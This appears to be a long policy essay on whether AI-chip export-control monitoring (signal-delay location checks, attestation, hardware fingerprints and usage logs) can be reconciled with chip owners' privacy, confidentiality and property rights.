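# Whether on-chip monitoring and location verification can coexist with owners' privacy rights

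## AI chips, their owners and the case for monitoring them

On-chip monitoring uses functions inside a processor to report where the processor is, what software it runs or how much work it has done. Researchers and US legislators have proposed such functions for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models in data centres. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, but smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of them into China. A chip that reported its location would make smuggling easier to detect. However, the chip is private property, and it would send information about its owner to somebody else for as long as it runs.

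### From designer to user

The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's H100 and the later Blackwell series, which includes the B200 and B300. Developers of leading AI models link tens of thousands of these chips together, so a country that cannot buy them in large numbers has trouble competing. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, says the United States aims to keep a lead in the most powerful chips for geopolitical and technological advantage.

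The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, issued the first of them on 7 October 2022, revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and has changed them several times since. In January 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began to judge certain exports to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. In May it reminded exporters, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that they need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a listed group of countries that includes China, even if the company is located elsewhere. In November the department added a licence requirement for the most advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand,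 Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported. A reporting function built into a chip today may well outlast several more such revisions.

AI chips pass through several other firms between the designer and the user. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips that US companies sell abroad. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo then install them in servers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that others buy through a few large distributors, which sell to small resellers scattered around the world. Each sale is an opportunity for diversion, the transfer of a chip to a country or user that its export permission does not cover. Erich Grunewald, who studies the trade at the Institute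 for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual pattern to Transformer for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*: a shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into Malaysia or another third country, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

### How many chips go astray

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar median estimate of 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many of these chips were newer and faster than the H100, so together they equal about 660,000 H100s in computing power, or roughly a third of China's total.

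Epoch AI, a research institute, used two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It adjusted this total down for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and up for smuggling that nobody has noticed, arriving at a median estimate of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of black-market vendors in China by the likely sales of each, and gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

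The estimated total depends almost entirely on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allows that investigators may have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of diverted chips. If they had detected exactly 300,000, an 80% detection rate would imply a total of 375,000 and a 10% rate a total of 3 million. The published range is narrower, partly because averaging the two estimates makes the extremes less extreme.

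Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had put the 2024 figure at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000, and called some of its own marketplace data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model in its market-based method, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built a third estimate on the CNAS number. The safest reading is that at least 100,000 chips have been diverted and that nobody knows how many more.

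### Why BIS loses sight of chips

BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks abroad. These sources reveal little about where a chip is now. Avellar and Grunewald point out that export filings record what a company has shipped over time. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require anyone to log which chips are in a building today. Only data centres with a special pre-approved status must keep such inventories and report on them twice a year.

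Responsibility also weakens as chips are resold. Foreign resellers remain liable under US law, but Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later resale only if they knew that the buyer meant to divert the chips. They are not allowed to ignore warning signs, however. BIS may need a foreign government's help to examine a foreign reseller's books or premises.

A site visit does not always reveal that chips are missing. US prosecutors allege in a 2026 indictment that three men with ties to Super Micro set up dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to stand in for machines that had already gone to China, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers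 containing Nvidia's B300 chips and named an Nvidia manager as the central figure.

BIS also has little money for this work. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. Money may not be the only problem, since former Commerce officials told CBS News for *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) that the department failed to act on evidence it already had. No on-chip function would fix that, because someone would still have to follow up on location alerts.

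BIS lacks leads, however, and the case for using monitoring to supply them is fairly strong. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that location checks would flag chips outside their intended places and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. Feldgoise and two colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than a check that times a chip's replies to trusted servers. Inspections also intrude on owners. Under Avellar and Grunewald's version, a company would hand over its serial numbers, shipping logs and a map of its racks before the inspectors arrived. An owner who has to accept some kind of check might reasonably prefer the electronic one.

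A chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in a Singapore server may be running cloud services for an American company or may belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in either case. The rules increasingly depend on such differences. The May guidance concerns a buyer's parent company, and the Commerce Department described the November rule as a way to stop customers from getting around the controls by remote computing. As this continues, location reports can settle less, and pressure grows for mechanisms that report on customers and their work.

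### Device keys, attestation and sealed processors

Most proposals rely on a device key, a secret number that only one chip holds. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone can use a matching public number to check the signatures but not to forge them.

Suppose, as a toy example, that a chip's secret key is 7 and its maker has published the numbers 3 and 33. A server sends the chip a random number, 4. The chip raises 4 to the seventh power to get 16,384, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 16. The server then raises 16 to the third power to get 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the number it sent, so the reply came from a holder of the secret key. If the server sends 5 next time, the correct reply is 14, so an eavesdropper who recorded the 16 cannot pass the check by repeating it. Anyone could work out the secret key with numbers this small, but real keys are far too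 large for that.

The exchange shows that a particular chip has just replied. It does not reveal where the chip is, who owns it or what it is computing. But every reply is checked against the same public numbers, so anyone who keeps the replies can tell that they came from one chip and build up its history. This property, called linkability, matters a good deal for privacy even when each reply is harmless on its own.

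Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or software that a distant party can check. To attest to its software, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the code it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint along with the challenge that party sent. If the code changes, so does the fingerprint.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data secret and unaltered, even from the person who operates the machine. A hospital that rents a chip in somebody else's data centre can protect its patients' privacy by asking for an attestation that the TEE is active before it sends any records. A TEE could also shield a monitoring program from the chip's owner, so that part of the owner's machine would be accessible only to others.

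### Whose chip, and whose secrets

Talk of "the owner's privacy" conflates several parties. For example, an investment fund in Singapore might buy servers from an American exporter and lease them to a data-centre company in Malaysia, which rents computing time to a group of hospitals. The chip's designer wants to keep its foreign customers. The exporter wants evidence that it met the terms of its licence. The fund, which owns the chips, wants to be free to move or sell them. The data-centre company, which operates them, doesn't want its rivals to learn how much of its capacity is idle. The hospitals have their own reasons to keep their work private, and their patients' medical scans pass through the chips' memory.

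Arrangements like this are common enough to concern regulators. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). This is a problem for privacy because the fund could accept monitoring as a condition of purchase without the hospitals or their patients having agreed to it.

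The parties also make different kinds of claims. Personal privacy belongs to individuals, and revealing that a chip is in Malaysia hardly affects it, whereas a detailed record of a hospital's computations might. Business confidentiality covers what a company would hide from competitors, such as how many chips it has, who its customers are or the scale of a model it is training. Property concerns the owner's control of the chip, which includes using, altering, moving and reselling it, and keeping others out of it.

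A monitoring mechanism can protect confidentiality and still interfere with the owner's property, or the reverse. Avellar and Grunewald discuss random return requests, under which BIS would pick a chip by serial number and give its owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Such a request reveals nothing about what the chip has computed, but it deprives the owner of the chip for days. They think the burden is small because data centres already replace faulty chips routinely. Copying a usage log, which records what a chip has computed or for how long, would not interrupt the chip's operation but would expose customers' secrets.

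### Four questions for any mechanism

Whether a monitoring design is tolerable depends on what it reveals and to whom, whether the owner can inspect or refuse it, and what prevents it from being used more widely later.

A monitoring mechanism also reveals whatever a recipient can infer from its reports. A single report that one chip is in Malaysia reveals little, but daily reports from each of an operator's 20,000 chips would show how fast the operator was growing and when it opened a new site. Avellar and Grunewald rate location checks based on signal timing as "not invasive" and on-site inspections as "invasive", but their scale measures the access a method requires, not what someone could learn from years of stored results.

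Who receives monitoring data matters as much as what the data contains. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, answer fears of state surveillance by pointing out that the data would go to companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that those companies would notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This restrains the government but does less to protect business confidentiality, because the company that holds the data may be the owner's supplier, with a commercial interest in knowing how heavily customers use its chips.

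A monitoring mechanism is imposed on chip owners unless they can inspect it and refuse it. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments that they thought likely to go to China, according to a Reuters report that Reason quotes in *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Recipients cannot object to a tracker they don't know about. Disclosure only partly solves this problem. When Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, the company replied that they contained no kill switches or backdoors, but buyers who cannot examine the chips have to take its word for it. A right to refuse is also worth little if owners who refuse get no export licence and therefore no chips.

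The risk that monitoring tools will be put to wider use is the hardest to judge in advance. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, see value in hardware monitoring as a way to learn about the private development of the largest models, but warn that governments or others could use the same tools against people who use the hardware for legitimate purposes. Legislators can forbid such use and later allow it. A chip that physically cannot record more than its location offers firmer protection, but much of a chip's behaviour depends on firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, which the designer can replace after the sale. An update could expand a narrow monitoring function, and an owner who cannot read the firmware may have no way to tell.

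## Location verification by signal delay and what it reveals

Most proposals would add one narrow monitoring function to firmware, a timing test. A trusted server asks a chip to sign a message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. Most later proposals build on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2024. They left open who should run the checks and what oversight would prevent misuse of the results. These questions matter to owners because the test can reveal very little or a good deal, depending on its setup.

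### From challenge to distance

The test needs landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number to sign with its device key, checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. The chip doesn't need a reliable clock because the landmark measures the time.

The signal has to cover the distance twice, so the chip can be no farther away than this:

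distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. If a message from a landmark server in Singapore to a chip and back takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server at fibre speed. If part of the route might have gone by radio or satellite, the safer limit is 1,500 km. Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so either limit excludes mainland China.

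Neither figure is precise enough to identify a building, or even a country. The area within 1,000 km of Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and part of southern Thailand. The November rule requires licences for the most advanced chips going to each of those countries, yet a chip that its buyer quietly moved from Singapore to Jakarta could still pass this check.

IAPS states the bound using one-way time, so it doesn't divide by two, which can cause confusion when comparing published figures. In its worked example, a signal from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way to reach a landmark in Osaka, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka and can't be in China. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the circle's radius grows to 4,848 km, which covers Japan and much of China. From this second result alone, the chip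 could be in China or elsewhere in the circle, so an investigator would have to find out where it is.

The assumed signal speed can change the result of the check. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the bound for the chip in Tokyo grows from 933 km to about 1,400 km, and the circle reaches Shanghai. The check then no longer clears the chip, even though its owner has done nothing wrong. After some trials with real network timings, IAPS thought this stricter assumption might cause such failures in more than half of cases.

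Internet traffic also takes detours. IAPS describes a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, although the two cities are about 7,500 km apart. Round trips from Seoul to Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than those from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away. A reply that slow gives an upper bound of 35,600 km on the chip's distance. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so the bound doesn't rule out any location.

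*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a fast reply indicates that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow reply does not indicate where it is. A slow reply alone therefore should not count against an owner. People who control the network around a chip can also distort delay estimates, so even a fast reply does not prove the chip's location.

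### How small the circle can get

With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles around them overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this as triangulation and notes that turning each delay into a distance and combining the distances are separate technical problems.

Alpay and Alpay's measurements show how much the result depends on where the landmarks are. They first checked a rented machine in Sofia against 30 distant landmarks. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The overlap of the circles excluded nine of eleven false locations but not Reykjavik, and they needed other network evidence to distinguish it from Sofia. For a B200 chip they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 79 km. Measurements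 from 168 devices together placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre, after they discarded one device that reported a physically impossible time. An older V100 chip had fewer devices nearby, and the same method placed it only to within 270 km.

Supporters usually describe location checks as coarse. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the method would give a general, country-level location (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates its precision as relatively low. These descriptions fit a sparse network of landmarks. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that the measurement can be very precise if a landmark is close to the chip, and IAPS suggests that dense networks might eventually confirm a chip's location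 to a single data centre. IAPS sees clear advantages in the finer resolution and mentions the privacy drawbacks only in a footnote.

Coarse location estimates protect owners' privacy only as long as the operator keeps the network of landmark servers sparse. The operator could add servers later without modifying the chips or asking their owners. Any promise to owners that location will stay coarse therefore has to limit where landmarks are placed or how precisely results are stored.

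Signal-delay checks can also cast false suspicion on honest owners. An undated, unsigned design note that builds on Brass and Aarne's work and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes replacing the physical speed limit with a curve fitted to real traffic between landmarks. The circles would be smaller, but because the curve would cover only about 95% of observed measurements, some chips would appear closer to a landmark than they are. If several circles then fail to overlap properly, a chip may seem to have moved when it has not. The note recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging only a consistent pattern. That is sensible, but protecting owners this way requires a longer record of where their chips have been.

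### What the landmark operator learns

The landmark's operator learns from a single successful check which chip replied, when it replied and roughly how far away it was. The check does not disclose the customer's data, the model on the chip or the computation under way. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal "not even where exactly the chip is" (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a similar case and adds that chip companies already collect more invasive operating data.

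The connection that carries the signed reply reveals more than the reply itself. Under the scheme in the unsigned design note, the first landmark passes the chip's network address to other landmarks so that they can measure it too. That address often points to a particular internet provider or company. The note also suggests tracing the route that messages take, looking the address up in databases of known networks and consulting internet providers when a reading looks odd. An investigator who did all this would learn far more about the owner than the chip's distance from a landmark.

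Repeated checks reveal more than any single check. Suppose a company near Singapore has 4,000 chips, and all of them respond to a landmark there in about 3 milliseconds. In March, 1,500 of those chips stop responding for a week and then respond in 9 milliseconds. The landmark operator can infer that the company has opened a second site farther away, with over a third of its capacity. A rival would pay for that information, and the landmark operator can get it without seeing any customer's work.

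IAPS lists inferences of this kind among the benefits. A change in a chip's usual delay could show that it has moved, though a change in the data centre's internet connection might look the same. A large cluster of chips in one region might indicate that somebody is training an AI model there, and the cluster's size would allow a rough estimate of the model's size. The claim that location checks reveal nothing about computation is therefore true of the messages but only partly true of the records. The estimate would require many chips and fairly precise locations, but a company may well regard the scale of its next model as its most valuable secret.

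A registry would make these records even more revealing. IAPS envisages one that lists each chip's identifier, buyer and place of deployment, and the unsigned note proposes linking location results to the chip's ownership history. If the registry gives the location as a warehouse in Johor and the timing test puts the chip within 80 km of it, anyone who reads both records has good reason to think the chip is in the warehouse, though the test alone could not place it that precisely. The federal record of chips that legislators have proposed would have the same effect.

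How much of this history exists would depend on how often the checks happen and who starts them. IAPS says that its mechanisms would allow no "invasive, unilateral monitoring", because owners would use them to make claims about their own chips. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would periodically ask an exporter or user to start a check, so the owner would at least know when it took place. But an owner who must answer to keep a licence is not volunteering a claim in the ordinary sense. A vendor can also remove the choice for commercial reasons. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia's timing software would be an optional update. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a year later Nvidia was requiring cloud operators outside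 the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool.

The test also requires changes to the owner's systems. According to the unsigned note, most AI chips need the server's ordinary processor to relay their signed messages. The owner must also let these messages through a firewall that would normally block them. These changes are modest, but they mean a monitoring program runs on the owner's server as well as inside the chip.

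Some of the disclosure is avoidable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that contacts landmarks without identifying itself, works out its position and attests only that it is in a permitted area.

### Satellites, cameras and inspectors

Other methods locate a chip much more precisely. IAPS puts the accuracy of GPS at about 3 to 100 metres and that of systems using cell towers or Wi-Fi at about 50 to 500 metres, compared with roughly 10 to 1,000 km for signal delay. However, GPS signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and both alternatives are relatively easy to spoof and typically need an antenna or other added hardware. For an export check, they reveal a chip's location more precisely than the government needs, and the result is less reliable.

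Avellar and Grunewald rated the delay check and several kinds of inspection for effectiveness and for the access each requires. They did not rate GPS or network-based location. The table lists their ratings alongside each method's precision and the results of a CSET assessment published in October 2026.

| Method | Precision | Effectiveness | Access required | Met CSET's four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
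| GPS | About 3–100 m | Not rated | Not rated | No |
| Network-based location | About 50–500 m | Not rated | Not rated | No |
| Signal delay | About 10–1,000 km | High | Not invasive | Yes |
| On-site inspection | Individual chip | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Remote video inspection | Rack or chip | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | No |
| Guided video walkthrough | Rack or chip | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
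| Random return request | Country or region | High | Relatively invasive | No |

The rating for remote video looks too lenient from an owner's point of view. Avellar and Grunewald have in mind fixed cameras like those nuclear inspectors use, each within view of another so that nobody can cover one unseen. Installing them takes a single visit, which explains "for setup only". The cameras would then record people working in the building and the equipment they handle for as long as the cameras stayed in place. Many owners would probably prefer a guided walkthrough, which needs more cooperation from staff on the day but is temporary.

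On-site inspections produce a lasting record too. Inspectors would photograph the equipment, copy the inventory records and upload both to a BIS database. They would also see neighbouring machines, which may belong to customers unconnected to the export licence. Return requests avoid this because the owner sends the chip to the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would be a small burden, citing a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre where staff replaced about 0.45% each year because of faults, or nine in every 2,000. BIS could also lend the owner a substitute while it examined the original.

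Another option is for neighbouring systems to check continually that they are still together, a technique Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. If one were removed, the others would detect it. The seller would learn only whether the group was intact, not where it was. This is less intrusive, but a smuggler who moved the whole group would not trigger an alert, and Grunewald told Transformer that some illicit shipments contain 10,000 chips.

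### The CSET assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assesses whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

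CSET's verdict on mail-in inspections conflicts with that of Avellar and Grunewald, who rate the very similar return request as highly effective. They disagree partly because they use different standards. Avellar and Grunewald think a method is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, and they expect BIS to combine several. CSET set a minimum for methods that a company could rely on to meet a legal requirement. A return request could fall short of CSET's minimum and still catch smugglers.

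None of the four criteria concerns the owner's privacy. The cost simulations, in which physical inspections never outperformed delay checks, also leave it out. Their result is impressive because it held across a wide range of assumptions, but detections per dollar do not measure what an owner loses when an inspector photographs a server room or a landmark operator keeps five years of results. Leaving privacy out probably does not change the ranking here, since the cheaper method also needs less access. The omission would matter if BIS used the savings to check every chip every hour.

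Feldgoise described signal delay as the most viable method the researchers reviewed, but said it has "serious limitations". He considers it unknowable how much smuggling the method would deter. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. An owner who objected to one kind of check could then choose a different one, which is a limited form of consent.

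Avellar and Grunewald point out that no network of landmarks can locate a chip until somebody has installed it, switched it on and connected it. The method therefore cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is when much of the diversion takes place. The first sign of trouble may be that a chip never replies, but a chip would also fail to reply if an honest buyer's data centre opened late.

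### Cost and readiness

Published cost estimates are low but differ more than they first appear to. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It assumed several dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. That annual range matches an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each.

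Part of the gap comes from the price per server, but the number of servers matters more for owners. A few dozen landmark servers could show that most chips are outside China. Several hundred would locate chips more precisely, and the unsigned note cites research that achieved a precision of around 100 km in the United States with 450 landmarks. Even the largest cost estimate is less than 3% of the budget the administration has requested for BIS, so cost alone is unlikely to keep the number of servers low.

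The basic exchange works on existing hardware. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has run on Nvidia's H100, and Transformer adds that the demonstration used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service, which makes rented landmarks plausible. But a demonstration on cooperative hardware does not establish how many false alarms a scheme would generate across hundreds of thousands of chips, and owners would bear the consequences. Estimates of the time needed range from about six months, an IAPS figure cited by Transformer, to two to four years in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

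### Identifying a chip by its physical fingerprint

Timing a reply is useful only if the right chip sent it. If somebody extracted a chip's device key, another machine could answer in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) note that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences, which make even two chips of the same model behave slightly differently.

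The test program makes the chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. Tiny physical differences affect the order in which the units reach the counter, and that order forms the fingerprint. A starting number called a seed determines which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint from the same chip. The manufacturer would run the program with many seeds before selling a chip and store the results. After the sale, a landmark would send one of these seeds, time the answer and compare it with the stored fingerprint. It would use each seed only once, so that a recording of an old answer would be useless.

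Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200 chips, running the program ten times for each of two seeds. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to match the other two to it. A single run identified the correct chip 98.8% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. Taking the better match from two runs raised the figure to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

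These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a very small population. If the single-run error rate stayed at 1.2% in a data centre with 20,000 chips, each round of checks would misidentify about 240 of them. Unless the manufacturer collected more fingerprints from each chip, the rate would probably rise, because a larger population contains more near-matches. Tee and Happel also haven't yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes and years of use, or that nobody could compute the answer without the chip.

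Another difficulty is that the program takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than a 10-millisecond round trip. If its running time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance estimate would be uncertain by 2,900 km at fibre speed. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent. Until they or others achieve this, the fingerprint may identify the chip that replied but make the measurement of its location unreliable.

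Alpay and Alpay built a different fingerprint from the time each part of a chip takes to reach its memory. It stayed almost unchanged on one chip through six hours at full load. They told two chips apart without error, but the two were different products, so the test was easier than telling apart two H200s. More important for privacy, they needed no special access. A customer who rents a chip can take its fingerprint by running an ordinary program, without the manufacturer's help and without the owner knowing.

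If a customer rents a chip from one company in Kuala Lumpur in January and from another in Jakarta in June, and finds the same fingerprint, the customer learns that one company's hardware went to the other. Both companies may have wanted to keep that private. Customers who pooled their fingerprints could follow a whole fleet from owner to owner. The main part of Tee and Happel's method, the counter race, comes from 2025 research by Hohentanner and colleagues on the privacy risks to users of fingerprinting devices through a web browser, though here it serves as a tool for regulators.

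The owner could not reset such a fingerprint as one resets a password, because it is a property of the silicon. If somebody stole the manufacturer's records, the only complete remedy would be to stop using the chip. Device keys are often permanent too, because manufacturers fuse them into the hardware. But the chip's designer can restrict who may request a signature from a key, or let the chip use temporary keys with outsiders, whereas anybody who can run code on the chip can measure its fingerprint. It is uncertain how ageing affects fingerprints, but one that drifted over the years would become less of a threat to the owner and less useful to the regulator.

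To make the system more secure, Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and holding some back, so that an adversary who had defeated all the known ones would still have to worry about the others. This would create a further problem for owners, who would have to run programs on their chips that nobody outside the monitoring body had seen. With a published program and a device key, an owner can at least examine what the check does before agreeing to it.

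## Attestation and usage logs: what a chip says about its work

A chip's location does not show who is using it or for what, so researchers have proposed that AI chips also report on their software and their work. An owner might willingly share a list of serial numbers but refuse to disclose anything about a customer's model, so it matters which of these a proposal requires.

### From identity to content

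A hypothetical company in Johor rents out 1,000 AI chips to a dozen customers. The chips can supply 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month if they run around the clock. The table lists what the company might have to disclose, starting with the least revealing. Training means building a model, inference means running a finished one, and a model's weights are the numbers set during training.

| Disclosure | Example for June | What a recipient could work out |
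|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1,000 signed replies, each from a different device key | How many chips are running, and which ones reply again in July |
| Software state | 940 chips have the latest firmware and 60 an older release | Which machines may still have known security flaws |
| Amount of use | 432,000 chip-hours | 40% of capacity is idle, so the company may accept lower prices |
| Type of work | 300,000 chip-hours of training and 132,000 of inference | At least one customer is building a model, and how large it could be |
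| Content of the work | A customer's training data, settings and weights | Enough to copy the model |

Estimating a model's size takes only simple arithmetic. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts an H100 at 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, 300,000 chip-hours come to about 10²⁴ operations, a little over three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Usage totals can reveal more when they are reported frequently. A rival might learn more about a company's customers from a year of hourly totals than from a single statement that some chips were training a model.

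A regulator can sometimes settle a question with one of the less revealing disclosures. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 1,000 chips in Johor, running at full capacity, would need more than three years to perform that many operations. A regulator who knew only the number of chips could therefore rule out such a run on them, and would need a usage log only if a customer might be combining them with chips elsewhere.

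### Attesting to software

Attestation of a chip's software begins when the chip starts up. Before each piece of software runs, the piece already running computes a fingerprint of it, called a hash. The chip combines each new hash with the earlier ones, so the final number depends on every piece and the order in which they run.

Suppose a toy rule multiplies the running total by 7, adds the next piece's number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. Start-up code numbered 12, firmware numbered 45 and a driver numbered 8 produce totals of 12, 28 and 2. If somebody swaps in firmware numbered 46, the totals become 12, 29 and 9. A verifier who expects 2 and receives 9 can tell that something changed, but not what. Real hashes are so long that nobody can feasibly find different software that gives the same result.

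The chip then uses its device key to sign the final number together with the verifier's challenge. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends that the chip generate this key itself and that a TEE collect the measurements, which makes it harder for the operator to alter them in transit. The verifier checks the signature and compares the number with a reference value for approved software. Nvidia already offers this as a service and publishes the reference values in files called Reference Integrity Manifests.

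A hash conceals its input only if nobody can guess that input. The maker knows every firmware release, so it can hash each one and see which version a chip is running. If the chip measures only its firmware, this check reveals nothing about a customer's data. If the measurements also covered the customer's own program, the hash would still conceal the code, but it would show when two customers ran the same program or when one customer came back. Anonymous attestation can hide which chip is replying, but the hash of a distinctive program would still be recognizable.

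A correct attestation result shows that the chip runs approved software, but that software could still be harmful. The maker usually supplies both the firmware and the reference values, so an owner who distrusts the maker learns little. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that in such cases the owner and the verifier could produce the reference values together.

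Attestation also describes only the moment of the reply, but a usage log is complete only if the logging firmware never stops running. Baker and colleagues list several remedies, including attestation requests at random times and a counter that records any period without approved firmware. They also list an update that makes it impossible to turn off secure boot, the start-up check that rejects unapproved firmware. This update would disclose nothing about the owner's work, but it would permanently prevent the owner from choosing what firmware to install.

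### Shavit's snapshots

Later proposals for usage logs build on Shavit's, which concerns large training runs. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments the firmware would pause the chip, copy that part to the owner's storage and compute a hash of it. The owner would keep the copy, and the hash would either stay in memory that only the firmware can write to or go to a server that the inspector trusts. If a server were used, the chip could not resume until the server acknowledged the hash, so a server fault might halt the owner's business.

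The hash reveals almost nothing by itself, but the owner can't substitute a different copy later, because only the original will match it. The owner must also keep a "training transcript" containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site, to read the hashes, check the serial numbers and look for tampering.

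The owner would at first hand over only hashes of the transcripts. Later, a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection would open the transcripts, repeat short stretches of the training, and check that they lead to roughly the stored weights. It would then test whether the run broke any rule and report the result without showing the inspector the raw data.

Inspectors could catch a large run by examining a small share of the chips. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of saving at least one in a 30-day month. Suppose a run that had already passed the permitted size occupied 100 of the 1,000 chips in Johor for that month. A chip picked at random would have a 9.5% chance of holding evidence, and the inspector would have to examine 24 chips for a 90% chance of catching the run. If the run occupied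 500 chips, four would be enough. Shavit calculates that a company with 1,000 chips would face 243 inspections a year to catch runs the size of GPT-3, but only 29 to catch runs the size of PaLM, a Google model that took about eight times as much computing.

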